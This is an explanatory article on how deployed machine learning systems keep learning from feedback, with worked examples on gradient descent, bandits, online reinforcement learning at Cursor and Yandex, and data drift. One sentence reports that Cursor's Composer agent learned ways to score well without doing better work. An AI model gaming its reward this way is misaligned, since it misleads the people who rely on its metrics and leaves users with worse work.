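# How machine learning systems improve and adapt through continuous feedback, without step-by-step human direction

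## The learning loop and the parts people set

Machine learning is a way of making software in which people supply data and a measure of success, and a numerical procedure works out the program's behaviour from them. Spam filters, recommendation feeds and chatbots are made this way. For most products, the procedure eventually stops, and users get a program that stays the same until its makers build the next version. In some systems, the procedure keeps running. The system acts, the procedure alters it using information about the result, and the altered system acts again, sometimes several times a day for years. People decided what counts as success and where the data come from, but they don't decide on the individual alterations.

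### Models, objectives and updates

A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, starts with the small example of telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. The input is a list of sensor readings, and the output is a single number that should be close to 0 for an electron and close to 1 for a proton. The *training data* are simulated readings, each labeled with the correct answer. A *loss* measures how wrong the model is, here as the squared difference between its output and the correct answer, averaged over all the examples. Training means repeatedly changing the parameters to reduce the loss.

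The loss is one kind of *objective*, the quantity that the procedure tries to lower or raise. An objective to be raised is usually called a *reward*. The *update rule* computes new parameters from the data and the current parameters. Engineers choose its settings, such as the size of each change to the parameters. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI in physics, calls these settings *hyperparameters*, as opposed to the parameters that training adjusts.

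A model can reach a low loss on its training data by fitting the noise in the examples, so engineers also test it on examples from outside the training set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard term *overfitting* for scoring well on training examples but badly on new ones.

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a conference paper on systems that learn from rewards, defines *deployment* as integrating a trained policy into its intended environment, where it makes real decisions. A *policy* is the rule, usually a model, that maps a situation to an action.

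### One parameter, by hand

The most widely used update rule is *gradient descent*. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as repeatedly computing the slope of the objective at the current parameters and taking a step in the opposite direction.

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - (\text{step size}) \times (\text{slope at } w)$$

A model with a single parameter, w, is enough to show how the rule works. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)², which is zero when w is 3 and grows on either side. Its slope at w is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the slope is −6, so the rule adds 0.6. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the rule adds 0.48 and w becomes 1.08.

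| Step | w | Distance from 3 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 3.69 |
| 3 | 1.464 | 1.536 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 2.678 | 0.322 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 2.965 | 0.035 | 0.001 |

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, because the new distance is (w − 3) − 0.1 × 2(w − 3), which equals 0.8 × (w − 3). After t steps the distance is 3 × 0.8^t, so anyone can calculate the state of the system at step 1,000 without running it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* has a similar formula for any quadratic loss, with any number of parameters.

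People wrote the 3 into the loss and chose the step size of 0.1, but the program calculated the moves to 0.6 and 1.08 itself. The step size affects whether the program reaches 3 at all. At 0.5 it gets there in one move, at 1 it jumps between 0 and 6 forever, and at 1.1 every jump overshoots by more than the last.

Strictly speaking, this is *optimising* and hardly learning, because the formula already contains the answer. *Learning* begins when the answer has to come from data. Suppose a shop forecasts delivery times with a single number w. After each delivery, it moves w towards the observed time, going all the way after the first delivery, halfway after the second, a third of the way after the third, and so on. If the deliveries take 2, 4 and 3 days, w moves to 2, then to 3, and stays at 3. This is gradient descent on the squared error, one example at a time with a shrinking step size,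 and the textbook proves that w always equals the average of the observations so far.

*Adapting* means following a correct answer as it changes. If the loss in the first example changes to (w − 5)² once w has reached 3, the same rule moves w to 3.4, then 3.72, and to about 4.79 after ten steps. The shop's forecast adapts much more slowly. If the first thousand deliveries averaged 3 days and the carrier then slows to 5, another thousand deliveries raise w only to 4, because the steps have become tiny by then. A system that learns well can therefore adapt badly, and the reason may be a single setting, such as the step size.

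Behdin and colleagues distinguish learners by this same setting, the step size. A learner whose step size eventually goes to zero ends up committed to one set of parameters for all future actions, while one whose step size never reaches zero keeps searching. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, had similarly described a continual learning agent as one that carries out an implicit search indefinitely. The drawback is that with noisy data and a constant step size, w keeps jittering around the right value. A smaller step narrows the jitter but slows the approach.

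Large models use the same rule. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) mentions models with tens of billions of parameters and training sets of up to billions of examples. That is too much data to compute the true slope at every step, so the training program estimates it from a sample. For a model of that size, there is no longer a neat formula for working out on paper where the thousandth step will land.

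### When updating becomes a loop

A *learning loop* is a cycle in which a system acts, receives feedback, is updated and acts again, so its own activity keeps producing new data. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset also repeats, but the data stay the same whatever the model outputs.

In *Learning Loops in the Age of AI*, Bosch and Olsson (2026) draw on ten years of case studies and interviews with 17 industry experts. They observe that most companies get ample data back from their products but do not necessarily use it to improve anything. They use the term "learning loop" only when the data lead to an improvement, whether engineers or software make it. They also distinguish the operating loop, in which a product does its job, from the learning loop that changes the product. The two can run in different places. A central server, for example, may collect data from all the devices in the field,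 retrain a model and send it back to them.

A learning loop is *self-sustained* when it starts its next cycle without a new human instruction. A loop that restarts on a timer qualifies, even though people have supplied the goal, the data sources and the computing power, and can normally switch it off. The routine that Behdin and colleagues describe as usual for deployed systems does not qualify, because engineers start each new round of training after performance falls below a level that human experts have set. Behdin and colleagues would like to go further than a timer, to systems whose own experience determines when and in what direction they update.

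### Four cases near the line

**A thermostat** measures the room, compares the reading with the temperature someone dialled in, and switches the heating on or off. Feedback runs through it all day, and its actions change what it measures next. But its rule is the same after ten winters as on the first day. Bosch and Olsson set aside control loops of this kind because they hold a system steady, while a learning loop is supposed to improve it. A more usable test is whether the same input can later produce a different output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain adaptiveness in much this way, as behaviour that changes while the system is in use. (A program that rolled dice would also give different outputs, so the test can only rule systems out.)

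**A chess program frozen after training** is easy to confuse with one that never trained. The European Commission describes the second kind, a program that looks ahead by the minimax method, which assumes the opponent's best reply, and scores positions by rules that people wrote. Behdin and colleagues cite two game programs that did learn: TD-Gammon, which became strong at backgammon by playing against itself, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In both cases the makers stopped the learning before the matches. A chess program built this way learns in the laboratory but not during tournaments. Freezing does not always hurt performance, because the rules of chess do not change from year to year. In checkers, one program has solved the game outright, so further learning could not raise its win rate.

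A spam filter that retrains on a schedule can improve from user feedback without step-by-step human direction. *Training*, a page in the manual for the mail server Stalwart, describes one such filter. A user who moves a message into the Junk folder creates an example of spam, and a user who moves one out creates an example of legitimate mail. Every 12 hours by default, the server uses the examples that have come in since the last run to update a simple linear model trained by logistic regression.

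Users supply the labels by sorting their mail, but they don't direct the learning. None of them picks a parameter, and most probably don't know that their sorting also affects, to a lesser degree, how the filter treats everyone else's messages. The server can even add examples without them when other evidence makes a message's status certain, though Stalwart's *Automatic learning* notes the risk that a wrong example will train the filter incorrectly. Between training runs, the filter is as fixed as the chess program, so whether a system "keeps learning" depends partly on how long one watches it.

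**A chatbot with fixed parameters that keeps notes on its users** is the hardest case. In Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?* the notes are topics that the chatbot Claude saves during a conversation and draws on in the next. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a background process in April 2025 that compiles notes from past chats, with no need for a user to say "remember this". *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents get better with experience, contains a formula that covers both note-keeping and ordinary training:

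$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ is the parameters, s is what the system retains outside them, e is the experience available at stage n, and U is the update. In the spam filter θ changes, while in the chatbot only s changes. The chatbot can still give a different answer to the same question tomorrow, because s has changed.

A chatbot that keeps notes is learning in a broad sense, but whether it has a learning loop depends on what the notes contain. "Prefers short answers", written down after a complaint, is feedback on how well the chatbot did. "Travelling to Singapore in July" is a fact about the user and doesn't measure whether the answers are improving. Notes about past work come closer to feedback, but keeping them doesn't guarantee improvement. *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents sequences of five work assignments, in which later ones build on earlier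 ones. All 17 configurations tested had frozen parameters and could carry notes forward. Even with feedback and a second attempt at each assignment, the best configuration finished the whole sequence in 23.3% of tasks.

Besides the notes, there may be a second, slower loop. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user leaves the relevant setting on. This loop does change parameters, but in a later model.

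### Who fixes what

In a self-sustained learning loop, people set the goal, the data sources, the measure of success, the limits and the computing power. The training procedure then determines the model's parameters and, through them, its behaviour.

| | One-parameter example | Stalwart's spam filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Bring w to the target | Keep spam out of the inbox |
| Data sources | None: the target is in the formula | Users' sorting, administrators' uploads, automatic examples |
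| Measure | (w − 3)² | Logistic regression's loss on labelled messages |
| Limits | Step size, number of steps | A run every 12 hours, and none before 100 examples of each kind exist; 180-day storage of examples |
| Computing power | Pencil and paper | One machine per training run |
| Left to the procedure | 0.6, 1.08, 1.464 and so on | The weights, and so which messages land in Junk |

The goal and the measure have separate rows because they can differ. The European Commission makes a related distinction between a system's objectives, which are internal to it, and its intended purpose, which includes the setting where people mean to use it. Stalwart's designers had to deal with a small mismatch between goal and measure. Users report a lot of spam but hardly any legitimate mail, so a model trained only on new reports would become increasingly likely to label mail as spam. No user intended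 this bias, and nothing in the update rule would have flagged it. The designers balanced the training by adding a reserve of recent examples of both kinds.

People still set the goals of machine learning systems. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts learning autonomy into five tiers, and an agent sets its own research goals only at the top tier. Products such as Claude Cowork and Codex are at the bottom tier and show early signs of the second, where an agent decides for itself what to retain and when to update.

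The choices people made are enough to calculate everything the procedure will do with (w − 3)², but not what the spam filter will do, because next month's weights depend on mail that spammers have not yet sent and on what users will do with it. This also makes the filter harder to inspect, since the server may replace a model by the evening after someone tests it on Monday morning. *Continual Learning* (2020), a work on forgetting in neural networks, favoured freezing models at deployment so that engineers could assess them and then release them without fear of uncontrolled changes. Behdin and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a fixed policy in a changing world either degrades or needs people to step in, and they count both as safety risks.

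## Feedback: how use becomes a signal to learn from

When a user moves a newsletter out of the Junk folder, Stalwart's spam filter receives the correct label for that message. A music service learns much less when a listener skips a song. The skip counts against the song that was playing, but gives no information about the thousands of others the service could have played.

In *supervised learning*, a system learns from right answers. *Bandit feedback* scores only the action the system took. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), who sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Most of the feedback people give by using a product is bandit feedback, which is less informative than being given the right answer.

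Feedback is *explicit* when a user deliberately gives an opinion and *implicit* when software infers one from behaviour. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that went through five rounds of improvement while serving real users. It compares versions of the agent by explicit feedback, using the share of valid ratings that were four or five stars. Few services can count on ratings, though. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), which describes a song recommender at the streaming service Yandex Music, notes that people mostly play music while doing something else, so the service has to rely on plays, skips and an occasional like.

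Feedback can also come late. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggested line of code within seconds, but a bug in that line may take weeks to surface. Some delays come purely from engineering. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks thumbnail images for games on Roblox. Players react at once, but the system takes in their reactions only in batches, often two to eight hours later.

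Finally, software can measure a key press, but someone or something has to judge the quality of code. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, a Microsoft report from November 2026, describes a model that proposes edits as a programmer types. During training, a large language model acts as the judge, and its pass-or-fail grade is the reward. Microsoft tests a version on real users only after it has been trained. The judge can grade edits that no programmer has seen, which makes feedback plentiful, but the editing model learns the judge's standards, which may differ from those of programmers.

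| Feedback | What it reveals | Explicit or implicit | Typical delay | Measured or judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving an email out of Junk | The right answer | Explicit | Hours | Judged by the user |
| Pressing Tab to accept code | A score for one suggestion | Implicit | Seconds | Measured |
| Skipping a song | A score for one song | Implicit | Seconds to minutes | Measured |
| Stars after a support chat | A score for one conversation | Explicit | Minutes | Judged by the user |
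| A language model's grade | A score for one output | Neither: no user takes part | Seconds | Judged by a model |

Measured feedback still needs interpreting. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a code-completion experiment in which an editor plugin reports a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else. The plugin can therefore report a rejection when the programmer has only stepped away. Acceptances are ambiguous too. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from projects with a lot of earlier acceptances, so an acceptance partly reflects the habits of the people involved. When the model generates code, the logs don't show whether it fits what the programmer is ultimately trying to do, which matters most.

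Feedback from use often includes no numeric score. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), real use mostly produces text, such as an error message or a description of what happened, which standard reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can't use directly. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) assumes feedback will be imperfect and tests its method with misleading comments, with feedback missing for half the tasks, and with scores but no comments, though the users were simulated.

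### Exploration and regret

Suppose a Roblox game has two thumbnails, A and B. The system has shown A ten times and got four clicks, and has shown B twice and got none. A rule that always picks the thumbnail with the better record will now show only A, so B's record will stay at zero out of two. Yet if B's true click rate were 60%, it would still get no clicks in two showings 16% of the time. The only way to find out whether B is better is to *explore*, which means sometimes showing the thumbnail that looks worse. Showing the one that looks better is called *exploiting*. A filter that learns the right label whichever folder it chose doesn't have this problem.

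*Regret* is the price of not having known the best option from the start. Over T showings it is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where μ* is the true click rate of the best thumbnail and μ with the subscript a_t is the true click rate of the one the system showed at time t. If the true rates are 40% for A and 60% for B, each showing of A costs 0.2 clicks on average. A rule stuck on A loses 200 clicks over the next 1,000 showings. One that tosses a coin every time loses 100, and goes on losing at that rate forever. A live system can't compute its own regret, because that would take the true rates, but designers can use regret to compare rules in theory and in simulation.

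*Thompson sampling* is a rule that explores less as evidence comes in. William Thompson proposed it in 1933, and *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), a thesis on such problems, credits it as the first bandit algorithm. In the version Zhao and colleagues use, the system keeps a *Beta distribution* for each thumbnail. This curve shows which click rates are plausible given the record so far, and it depends on two numbers, the clicks plus one and the misses plus one. A thumbnail nobody has seen starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Here A is at Beta(5, 7) and B at Beta(1, 3). For each new player, the system draws one random rate from each curve and shows the thumbnail with the higher draw.

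| B's record | B's distribution | Chance that the system shows B next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 clicks in 2 showings | Beta(1, 3) | 3/13, or 23% |
| then a click | Beta(2, 3) | 6/13, or 46% |
| or else a miss | Beta(1, 4) | 2/13, or 15% |

The system tries B again without anyone scheduling an experiment. One click doubles B's share of the traffic, and a run of showings without a click would shrink that share toward zero.

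The main alternative is an *upper confidence bound*. Instead of drawing at random, the system gives each option a bonus for being little known and picks the highest total. A common version, from 2002, is

$$\text{score} = \text{click rate so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

with t the total number of showings and n the number for that option. After twelve showings A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the system shows B. If nobody clicks, it shows B twice more before A overtakes. With either rule, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of showings, provided the true click rates stay put: going from a thousand showings to a million roughly doubles it. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) reports that the two have similar guarantees on paper, but that Thompson sampling usually has the lower regret in practice.

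Both rules look good when each reaction counts immediately. With Roblox's batches of several hours, exploration can become very wasteful, because Beta(1, 1) amounts to guessing that half the players will click on a new thumbnail. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the best existing thumbnail has a click rate of 9%, a newcomer has 1%, and the system updates after every 10,000 showings. A random number between 0 and 1 beats 9% about 91% of the time, so the newcomer gets roughly 9,100 showings before any miss counts against it. The system loses about 730 clicks compared with showing the best existing thumbnail instead. Zhao and colleagues propose choosing the newcomer's starting curve so that it beats the current best with a probability the engineers set, such as 1%. Their best setting collected 763 more clicks than the usual rule over the whole simulation, and the first batch can account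 for nearly all of that difference.

In a 20-day trial on the live platform, the new rule cut what Zhao and colleagues call regretted impressions by 21% and raised their measure of successful play by up to 0.20%. But the old rule also threw away the records of all existing thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, so part of the gain may come from keeping those records.

### From rewards to parameters

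Counting clicks works for choosing between two thumbnails, but the same half-written file almost never appears twice in a code editor. The editor's policy therefore has to be a model that applies what it learned in one situation to others, and training has to use the scores to adjust the model's parameters.

The code editor Cursor has a completion model, Tab, that learns in this way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, describe the method. (SpaceX has since acquired the company, as Cursor itself announced, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported the product's new name, Grok Build.) Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab can either show a suggestion or show nothing. The post illustrates the training with a simple reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts, −0.25 if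 the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

So showing a suggestion gives a higher average reward than showing nothing exactly when p is above 25%. The average reward for showing one is 0.15 at p = 0.4 and −0.15 at p = 0.1. The engineers set the 25% threshold through their choice of rewards, and rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would have made it 10%. But nobody tells the model what p is in a given file. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

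GitHub Copilot had earlier handled the same problem with a separate filter, a small model with 11 inputs that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor wanted the completion model itself to stop producing unwelcome suggestions, and for that it used a *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

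- θ stands for the model's parameters, and J(θ) for the average reward the policy earns with them. The left-hand side is the slope of that average. Because a higher reward is better, the procedure steps along the slope, where gradient descent steps against it.
- s is the situation, such as the open file and the cursor's position, and a is the action: a particular suggestion, or none.
- π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s.
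- R(s, a) is the reward that followed.
- ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes well-received actions more likely and, when the reward is negative, pushes the other way.
- E, the expected value, is an average over the situations that come up and over actions drawn from the policy itself.

The formula contains no description of the programmer. Nobody needs to know why people accept code, only whether they did.

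A policy with one parameter, z, is simple enough to update by hand. The policy shows a suggestion with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z is the *logit* of q. At z = 0, the policy shows a suggestion half the time. Let p be 0.4. The slope of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − q = 0.5 for showing a suggestion and −q = −0.5 for showing nothing.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward | Slope of log-probability | Reward × slope |
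| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shown and accepted | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Shown and rejected | 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Nothing shown | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.075 − 0.0375 = 0.0375. With a step size of 1, z moves from 0 to 0.0375, and the probability of showing a suggestion rises from 50% to 50.9%.

A single request yields 0.375, −0.125 or 0, never the slope itself, 0.0375. The scatter is almost five times as large as the average, so it takes about 2,200 requests of this kind to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the slope. At p = 0.26, just over the threshold, the same relative precision takes about 385,000 requests, although a wrong decision there does almost no harm.

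The policy explores through its own randomness, and it can lose the ability to explore. If q has dropped to 1%, the slope at p = 0.4 is only 0.0015, a twenty-fifth of its value at q = 50%. At q = 0, programmers see no suggestions in that situation, so the policy gets no reactions to learn from and keeps showing no suggestions, even if people would now accept its code.

### Why on-policy data forces frequent releases

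The formula averages over actions drawn from the policy that the procedure is about to update. Data drawn from that policy are called *on-policy*. Once an update changes the parameters, the existing log describes the previous version's behaviour.

In the worked example this hardly matters, since 50% and 50.9% are nearly equal. Updating a large model, however, also changes the code it writes, and the log contains no reactions to suggestions that the old version never showed. Engineers can partly correct for the mismatch by giving more weight to old examples that the new policy would produce more often, but the correction becomes erratic when the versions differ a lot. An action whose probability has risen from 1% to 50% gets fifty times the weight, so the update may depend on a few key presses.

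Cursor releases each new checkpoint to users, records their reactions, and uses those reactions to train the next one. In September 2025 one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that pace, many users use several versions of the model in a working day.

*TAGR* (2026) describes a way to get on-policy samples without showing them to users. It comes from the live-stream advertising system of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, which serves more than 400 million people a day. The training procedure periodically draws recommendations from the current policy, and a second model, the *reward model*, estimates how much engagement and income they would bring. Both models train on the same stream of user reactions. Because the reward for these samples is estimated rather than measured, errors in the reward model pass into the policy.

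### What Cursor got out of it

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in an average two-hour period. Jackson and colleagues report that the model they trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accept its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. The company is reporting on its own product, and its post gives neither the underlying accept rates nor a margin of error.

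A higher accept rate alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because a model can raise it by withholding doubtful suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) found in tests with real users that filters of this kind raised the accept rate but lowered the share of code that the tool completed. Tab seems to have avoided most of that loss. If the number of requests stayed the same, 0.79 times as many suggestions at 1.28 times the accept rate gives 1.01 times as many acceptances, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore. The two percentages don't show whether the accepted suggestions were as long as before.

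RLinf, which develops software for reinforcement learning, tried to reproduce Cursor's method. Each request gets only one response and one reaction, which rules out training methods that compare several answers to the same prompt. RLinf therefore used a method that scores each answer on its own and limits the size of each update. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, overtaking a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 6.5. But RLinf didn't have enough users, so a language model supplied both the ratings used in training and the final scores. The experiment therefore shows that the update procedure can raise a rating, but it provides little evidence about whether programmers' key presses are a good source of ratings.

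The Microsoft report on GitHub Copilot includes more about the uncertainty in its results. In an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to one version or another, its final editing model and some changes to the editor reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%. The result was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. In a separate test, the team kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, which reduced dismissals by 22.40%. Dismissals are a natural training signal, but the largest change in them here came from the editor alone.

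That is also why the models should be compared over the same period. *CARE* kept the older model, GPT-5.4, serving some users throughout. Engineers were repairing the software around the new model, so a rise in satisfaction could have come from the repairs.

### The Composer cycle

A completion model acts once and gets a reaction within seconds. Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe how Cursor extended the method to it. Each cycle has five steps:

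1. Cursor collects billions of *tokens* (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Data pipelines convert the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training procedure works out how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including one of its own called CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse.
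5. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live and starts producing the data for the next cycle.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in a day. Each version must pass the test in step 4 before it is released. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, but even then the signal is so noisy that progress requires large batches. According to the post, older data would also increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

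A company can build practice environments for a coding model, but Jackson and colleagues explain that the person directing the work is much harder to simulate than the computer. Learning from real use removes the error that comes from simulating that person. Practice environments remain in use, however. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the later Composer 2.5, describes reinforcement learning in a simulated setting.

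In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These figures also come from Cursor and have no error margins. The first two gains are modest, but they are better evidence than an accept rate because users have usually looked again at the code they keep. They are still proxies, and Composer did learn ways to score well without doing better work.

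A five-hour cycle also limits what can count as feedback. Most users respond within an hour of an edit, so the cycle can capture their responses, but it misses damage that appears after a month. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours at a time, and so to get feedback less often but on a finished piece of work.

### A recommender with new weights every ten minutes

Yandex Music runs a faster, self-sustained loop. *Sona Technical Report* describes SONA, a model that chooses the next song on smart speakers when the listener hasn't asked for anything specific. The system groups a listener's plays, skips and likes into a session, waits at least 15 minutes to include late reactions, and then passes the session to the training program. The system deploys new weights every ten minutes. The median delay between a listener's action and a live model that has learned from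 it is 45 minutes, and 99% of cases take no more than an hour.

SONA is trained with supervised learning rather than a policy gradient. It learns to predict songs that listeners engaged with, which are treated as right answers. This is simpler and less noisy than reinforcement learning, but those songs are not necessarily the best recommendations, because listeners can only engage with songs that they found themselves or that an earlier recommender played to them. A second model, refreshed daily, adds scores for songs that SONA proposes during training. SONA's developers want to try reinforcement learning but have not yet shown that it would help.

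In a seven-day A/B test with 15% of users in each group, SONA raised the number of active users by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. In the test it replaced a whole older system of more than 15 song finders and several ranking models, so the results don't show how much the ten-minute updates contributed. As of August 2026, Yandex had not put SONA on full traffic. It wanted to run a months-long test first, and had noticed that SONA drew on a smaller part of the catalogue than the old system.

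Updating a model faster may improve its accuracy only slightly. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) presents a way to cut a recommender's update delay from over 20 minutes to under a second, and reports accuracy gains of 0.04% to 0.24% over earlier fast-update methods.

How people define success can matter far more. In an earlier Yandex test, a model trained to rank liked songs above played ones, and played ones above skipped ones, raised listening time by 2.05% but left likes roughly unchanged. When engineers added a separate score for likes to the ranking, likes rose by 6.56%. Doubling that score's weight brought the increase to 11.93%, while the gain in listening time stayed between 2% and 2.5%.

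## Adaptation: following a changing world without losing old skills

Yandex's song recommender gets new weights every ten minutes, and Stalwart's spam filter gets them every twelve hours. Whether either interval is short enough depends on how quickly listeners' tastes and spammers' tricks change. Any update can damage something that already worked, so updating more often isn't automatically safer.

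### Two kinds of drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how that data relates to what the system predicts. Suppose a shop forecasts that deliveries take two days to city addresses and six to island addresses. If island orders grow from 10% of the total to half, the average delivery time rises from 2.4 days to 4. The inputs have changed, but the forecasts are still right because deliveries to each place take as long as before. If city deliveries start taking five days, the relation between address and delivery time has changed, and the city forecast stays wrong until something corrects it.

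Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, use probabilities to distinguish two kinds of drift. With X for the inputs and Y for the right answer, *covariate drift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed, and *real concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X). *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) also defines *label shift*, in which P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) does not. For a spam filter, label shift occurs when the share of spam rises but spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before.

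The kind of drift a model faces depends partly on its inputs. A shop that ignores addresses and predicts the same delivery time for every order can't distinguish a rise in island orders from a slower carrier, because both change the best prediction. If the model uses the address as an input, it doesn't need to change when island orders rise.

*Generalisation* means handling new cases without changing. For example, a model that forecasts from distance can be right about a village that has never ordered before, without any change to its parameters. Adaptation requires something in the system to change, and it may be unnecessary if the system generalises well or its environment is stable. *Black-Mamba* (2026) compares a frozen forecasting model with two versions that update during use. The three performed almost identically on most of the real benchmark series, and the study's diagnostics found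 material concept drift in only two of the data sets, exchange rates and traffic. On artificial series whose rule changed by design, both updating versions did much better than the frozen one. The version that updated at every observation beat the more selective one by only about 0.3% in mean squared error.

### Speed against noise

The simplest rule for following a moving target is

$$w(t+1) = w(t) + a\,(y(t) - w(t))$$

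Here y(t) is the latest observation and a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between w and y(t) that each step closes. Suppose the true value rises by 0.1 per step and each observation is the true value plus random noise. On average, each step removes a share a of the distance between w and the true value, while the rise adds 0.1. These balance when the distance is 0.1/a, so w keeps trailing the true value by that much on average.

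The noise needs a second calculation. Each update multiplies the noise already in w by 1 − a and adds a times the new noise. If σ² is the noise variance of one observation and v the resulting variance of w, then in the long run

$$v = (1-a)^2 v + a^2\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{a}{2-a}\,\sigma^2$$

The mean squared error is the lag squared plus v.

| a | Lag | Noise variance passed on | Mean squared error if σ² = 1 | Mean squared error if σ² = 10 |
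| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5% | 1.05 | 1.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 18% | 0.29 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 33% | 0.37 | 3.37 |

The setting a = 0.1 is the worst of the three when there is little noise and the best when there is a lot. Engineers therefore have to estimate both the noise and the speed of the drift, which may change. The setting also determines how quickly an observation loses influence. Its weight in w halves in about seven steps at a = 0.1 and in one step at a = 0.5.

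Systems that retrain on a window of recent data face the same trade-off between lag and noise. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, which predicts how fast a training job will run on different hardware so that the job can be sent to a suitable machine. LEAP retrains every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, and each job it places adds a measured speed to the next night's training data. A plain 30-day average of a quantity rising by 0.1 a day would trail it by about 1.5 and keep a thirtieth of the noise variance. *DriftGuard* (2026), on supply-chain forecasting, recommends short windows after a sudden change, to exclude data from before the change, and says that longer ones may suit gradual drift.

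### What theory guarantees when the best answer moves

These formulas assume a steady rise. Online-learning theory makes no assumption about how the data are generated, so its guarantees hold even if an adversary picks them. Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best fixed choice, while *dynamic regret* compares it with a sequence of choices that can change at every step. The guarantee for dynamic regret depends on P, the sum of the distances between consecutive choices in that sequence.

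Martin Zinkevich proved a bound of this kind for gradient descent in 2003. With a well-chosen constant step size, the total extra loss over T steps is at most

$$G\sqrt{T\,(D^2 + 2DP)}$$

where D is the width of the range of allowed answers and G is the steepest slope of the loss. The proof tracks the squared distance between the learner and the moving answer. A step that costs the learner a lot also brings it closer, except for a small overshoot, and the answer can undo the progress only by moving, which uses up P.

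If the shop's forecasts lie between 0 and 10 days and each day of error adds one unit of loss, then D = 10 and G = 1. Over 10,000 deliveries, the bound is as follows.

| Total movement of the best answer | Most the learner can lose per delivery, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 (0.1 per delivery, back and forth) | 1.42 |

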